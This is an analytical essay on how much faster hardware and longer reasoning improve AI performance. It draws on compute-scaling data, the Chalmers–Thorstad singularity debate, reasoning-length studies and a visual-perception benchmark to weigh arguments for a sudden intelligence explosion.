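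Faster hardware alone only makes a program produce the same answer sooner. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) describes a chess program that Alan Turing devised before any computer could run it. The program looked only two moves ahead, and calculating each move by hand took 15 to 30 minutes. A computer from 2017 could do the same calculation in under 5 ms, at least 180,000 times faster. The program would still choose the same move and miss any threat further ahead.

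A game program on faster hardware plays better only if it uses the saved time, for example to look further ahead. If every position allows ten moves, looking four moves ahead (counting both players' moves) means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means a million. In the same time, a computer 100 times faster can therefore look two moves further ahead, and one 10,000 times faster can look four moves further. In general, the number of extra moves is log k / log b, where k is the speed-up and b is the number of moves each position allows.

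### What ten times the computing buys

Thompson and colleagues collected decades of records on how performance rose with computing power. The table gives their results for four tasks.

| Task | Gain from ten times the computing | Share of the variation in performance that computing explains | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 104 |
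| Forecasting temperature three days ahead | error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | 22 |
| Predicting the shapes of proteins | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |

Each further tenfold increase in computing produced about the same gain, so exponential growth in computing led to roughly linear improvement. One reason can be seen in weather forecasting, where programs divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the blocks' length, width and height takes eight times the computing. American government forecasters had nearly a trillion times as much computing power in 2017 as in 1956. Between 1972 and 2017, their average error in forecasting temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8°F to 3.0°F.

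These figures don't isolate the effect of speed, because programmers were improving their methods while computers got faster. For example, a new search method greatly improved Go programs in 2006. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program running on a 1994 desktop computer could have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov. The protein result rests on only five programs.

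The evidence for chess and weather is cleaner. Deep Blue's designers estimated that making the IBM machine that beat Kasparov ten times faster would add 200 rating points, which is close to the historical figure. Weather forecasters can test the effect of a faster computer before they buy one. They let a calculation that normally has to finish in one hour run for two, and see whether the forecast improves.

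### The proportionality thesis

These results are relevant to the argument that intelligent machines would design ever more intelligent ones. Chalmers bases this argument on his *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each machine designed a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor would be over 100 times as intelligent as the first machine.

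Chalmers also describes how the thesis might fail. A 10% increase in intelligence might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so that the total gain would never exceed about 21%. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that the total gain from shrinking increases like these has a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument already requires every increase to have some minimum size, so the dispute is about whether machines could keep achieving increases that large.

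Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that they could. Chalmers's main evidence is that Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing important, even though the difference in their design ability was fairly small. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many people in Turing's day were cleverer than Turing but far less able to design a computer. Progress also takes more research than it used to. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18.

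Thorstad then uses the results of Thompson and colleagues to argue that intelligence grows more slowly than processing speed or memory. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few would say that computers had become that much more intelligent. If he is right, even exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to improve faster than exponentially.

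This is a good argument against expecting intelligence to keep pace with hardware, but Chalmers's thesis is about something else. Thompson and colleagues measured how well programs play and predict, not how well they design other programs. A 2018 blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, works out what would happen if design had the same diminishing returns as chess. Suppose that a machine's rate of progress depends on the logarithm of its intelligence, I:

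dI/dt = a log I

A machine with an intelligence of 1,000 would then improve only three times as fast as one with an intelligence of 10, and growth would be barely faster than linear. According to the post, this is very plausible for machine design, but nobody knows.

### Choosing a scale

Whether an improvement counts as linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess uses the Elo rating scale, on which a player rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the time, or odds of about 1.78 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.78. The table applies this to the chess result, ignoring draws.

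| Computing power | Rating gain | Odds of beating the original program | Games won against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100 | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |

The three columns describe the same programs, but with each tenfold increase in computing, the rating rises by the same amount, the odds of winning quadruple, and the share of games won rises by less and less. Thorstad says that nobody has yet supplied a plausible measure showing consistent exponential growth, but the odds of winning come close to being such a measure. Even the odds, though, grow by a smaller factor than computing does.

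Chalmers accepts that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled version, such as the logarithm. He therefore limits the argument to measures that fit people's intuitive sense of how intelligent something is. Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be too centred on human abilities. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about.

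Thorstad reasonably responds that choosing a scale on which intelligence grows exponentially helps Chalmers only if a higher score also brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design machines. One way to avoid the problem is to ask how long each new design takes, since that time does not depend on any scale of intelligence.

A faster program can also do more work instead of better work. With ten times the computing power, a chess program can play one game at a rating 242 points higher, or ten games at its old strength. In *rebooting the singularity*, an online discussion of a paper that Tom Davidson and a co-author wrote in reply to sceptics, a commenter objected that doubling the time ChatGPT spends thinking does not make its results twice as good. The co-author answered that copies of an AI researcher would work on many tasks in parallel rather than try to be more accurate on one.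 The commenter replied that five copies of ChatGPT would not produce an idea five times as good. Both points are right, so the return on extra computing power depends on how much of the research consists of separate tasks and how much depends on a few very good ideas.

### Clock speed and thinking speed

Knowing how fast a language model already thinks helps in measuring what it gains from faster hardware. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why a model running on a graphics chip is not millions of times faster than a person, even though the chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, far faster than any neuron fires.

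One tick is too short for any useful calculation. The basic operation in a language model is multiplying grids of numbers called matrices. On an A100, a chip that many AI companies used in the early 2020s, even a very small multiplication takes about 4.5 millionths of a second, or over 6,000 ticks. One large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 millionths of a second.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, a typical model passes numbers through about 100 layers, with at least two multiplications in each. The layers must run one after another, so at 0.1 ms per multiplication, a token takes 200 × 0.1 = 20 ms, and the model writes 50 tokens a second. By the post's estimate, that is roughly 20 words a second, compared with perhaps one for a person typing quickly.

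The chip can work on many people's requests during the same 20 ms, so it can produce far more than 50 tokens a second in total. But each token depends on the ones before it, so no single answer arrives sooner. Adding chips makes it easy to answer more questions at once, while shortening the chain of steps behind one answer is much harder.

Faster chips and better designs can raise the figure of 50. In the comments on the post, an engineer who works on AI chips calculated that hardware with a separate circuit for every connection in a model could run about a million times faster than a brain, but would need over 300,000 times as much silicon. The post's author doubted the speed estimate because signals would take too long to cross such a large chip. The engineer replied that designers would split it into many linked chips, but did not expect anyone to build it, since slower hardware shared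 by many users is better value for money.

### How much longer reasoning helps

The time a model takes also depends on how many tokens it generates. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much effort the model puts in. A chip ten times as fast lets a model write ten times as many tokens in the same time. Experiments that vary the length of reasoning therefore also show how much answers could improve with faster hardware.

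Some problems need the extra steps. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) tested models on logic puzzles. As the puzzles grew, the accuracy of models that had to answer directly soon fell to chance or below. Models trained to reason stayed nearly perfect, and their reasoning lengthened in proportion to the size of the puzzle. Faster hardware would not have helped the models that answered directly, because they couldn't use the time it saved for more reasoning.

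On other tests, the gains shrink. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of computing, the same pattern as in chess, but then levelled off. This happened early for easier mathematics tests and much later for hard mathematics and science questions.

Reasoning for longer can make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave two fairly small models between 500 and 16,000 tokens for each of 60 competition mathematics problems. Each extra 500 tokens helped less than the last, and accuracy fell beyond about 12,000 tokens. A program can avoid this loss by stopping early, so a faster chip wouldn't necessarily reduce accuracy.

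Some reports that link long reasoning to poor results are not evidence of this kind. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 (2025) solved 84% of the easiest puzzles but only 6% of the hardest, while the average length of reasoning across all the models tested rose several-fold. The difficulty of the puzzles probably caused both the longer reasoning and the failures. Still, the result shows that these models could not solve such puzzles just by writing more.

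*InfoOrgBench* (2026) tested AI agents on organising scattered information into a hierarchy, a task with no single line of reasoning to follow. Setting one system to high effort lowered its average score by 1.0 point, which is within the range of chance. This was a weak test, since the system used only 12% more tokens. Combining three runs by majority vote took three times the computation and added only 0.5 points. Choosing the best of the three by checking them against the correct answer added 4.5 points, which shows that the system had often produced a better answer that the majority vote missed.

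### A weak part that is not slow

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent example of one part holding back the rest. The study tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four similar ones. Under the strictest score, a model passes a group only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts.

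The table gives this score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It wrote an average of 29 tokens of reasoning per question at low effort and 6,616 at high effort, about 230 times as many.

| Type of question | Groups | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and symbols | 40 | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Reasoning and language | 18 | 63.1% | 83.7% |
| Space and position | 27 | 67.9% | 73.1% |
| Vision | 51 | 66.8% | 69.9% |
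| All | 136 | 63.1% | 80.5% |

When the model's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, the number of groups it failed fell from about 50 to about 27. Failures in mathematics fell from 18 to one, but failures in vision fell only from 17 to 15. Vision therefore became the main obstacle, just as the critical path shifts when one stage of a process gets faster. Even if longer reasoning eliminated every other failure, those in vision would limit the overall score to about 89%.

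Other models showed the same pattern. Across all 18, greater effort raised scores by an average of 28.5 points on following strict instructions about wording or format, but by only 1.9 on counting objects in pictures. About 73% of all wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on visual questions that people find easy.

A likely explanation is that the model reasons from what it has already perceived in the picture. If it has missed a mug, thinking longer won't correct the count. This differs from the problem Amdahl's law describes, in which one part takes too long, because extra speed would not correct these models' mistakes in perception.

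Vision may be a smaller share of the problem in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues looked for weak spots by keeping only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They also gave the models no tools. In practice, a model might avoid some of its errors by running a program to enlarge part of a picture.

### Many modules

*Why AI may not foom* argues more generally that if intelligence is spread fairly evenly over many different modules, upgrading one of them does little for the whole. "Foom" is slang for a sudden, runaway increase in an AI's intelligence. In the post's example, a programmer spends 5% of her time looking through old code, so even a perfect tool for that would make her only about 5% faster.

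If twenty modules each take a twentieth of the time, making one of them ten times faster makes the whole about 5% faster. Speeding up ten of them by the same factor makes the whole 1.8 times as fast, and speeding up 19 makes it 6.9 times as fast. The post contrasts computer chips, where making transistors smaller improved almost everything at once, with compilers, the programs that translate code into a form a computer can run. Three decades of compiler research made typical programs only three to eight times faster.

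The same post also suggests that six contributions to intelligence might multiply, including processing speed, the number of connections per neuron and the quality of a mind's methods. If they did, raising any one by 20% would raise intelligence by 20%, and raising all six by 20% would triple it. Both accounts can be true, because times add up while some contributions to ability may multiply. But the chess results don't quite fit simple multiplication, since doubling a program's computing raises its odds of winning by only about 50%.

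Human evolution is the best evidence that improvements to different parts of a mind multiply each other's effects. *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom* argues that each gain in animals' abilities usually took an exponential increase in brain size. Our ancestors' brains only tripled over five or six million years, yet their abilities grew enormously, perhaps because several features of the brain improved together. *Why AI may not foom* points out that education also accounts for part of this growth, since hunter-gatherers could not design modern machines.

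The usual reply to the many-modules argument is that an economy also has many different parts, yet economies have grown enormously. When one material or process slows the rest, people have a strong incentive to improve it or find a substitute, as they did when they replaced whale oil with mineral oil.

The same could happen with the twenty modules. Suppose engineers double the speed of one module each month, always choosing the slowest. After the first month, the whole is less than 3% faster. After 20 months it is twice as fast, and after 200 months it is 1,024 times as fast. If one module can't be improved, the whole can never be more than 20 times as fast, unless the engineers can do without that module.

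This is a good argument against the view that having many parts rules out large improvements. It gives less support to the idea of a sudden leap, because economies grew over generations, and no support to the idea that speeding up a single part would be enough. It also applies better to software than to brains, since engineers can replace a troublesome part of a program.

Language models' vision has improved in this way. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 84% on the vision questions in *Humanity's First Exam* at low effort, while its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 74% at the highest effort. Across the whole test, the newer model averaged 14 reasoning tokens per question at these settings and the older one averaged 382, so the gain in vision came from a better model rather than more time to think.
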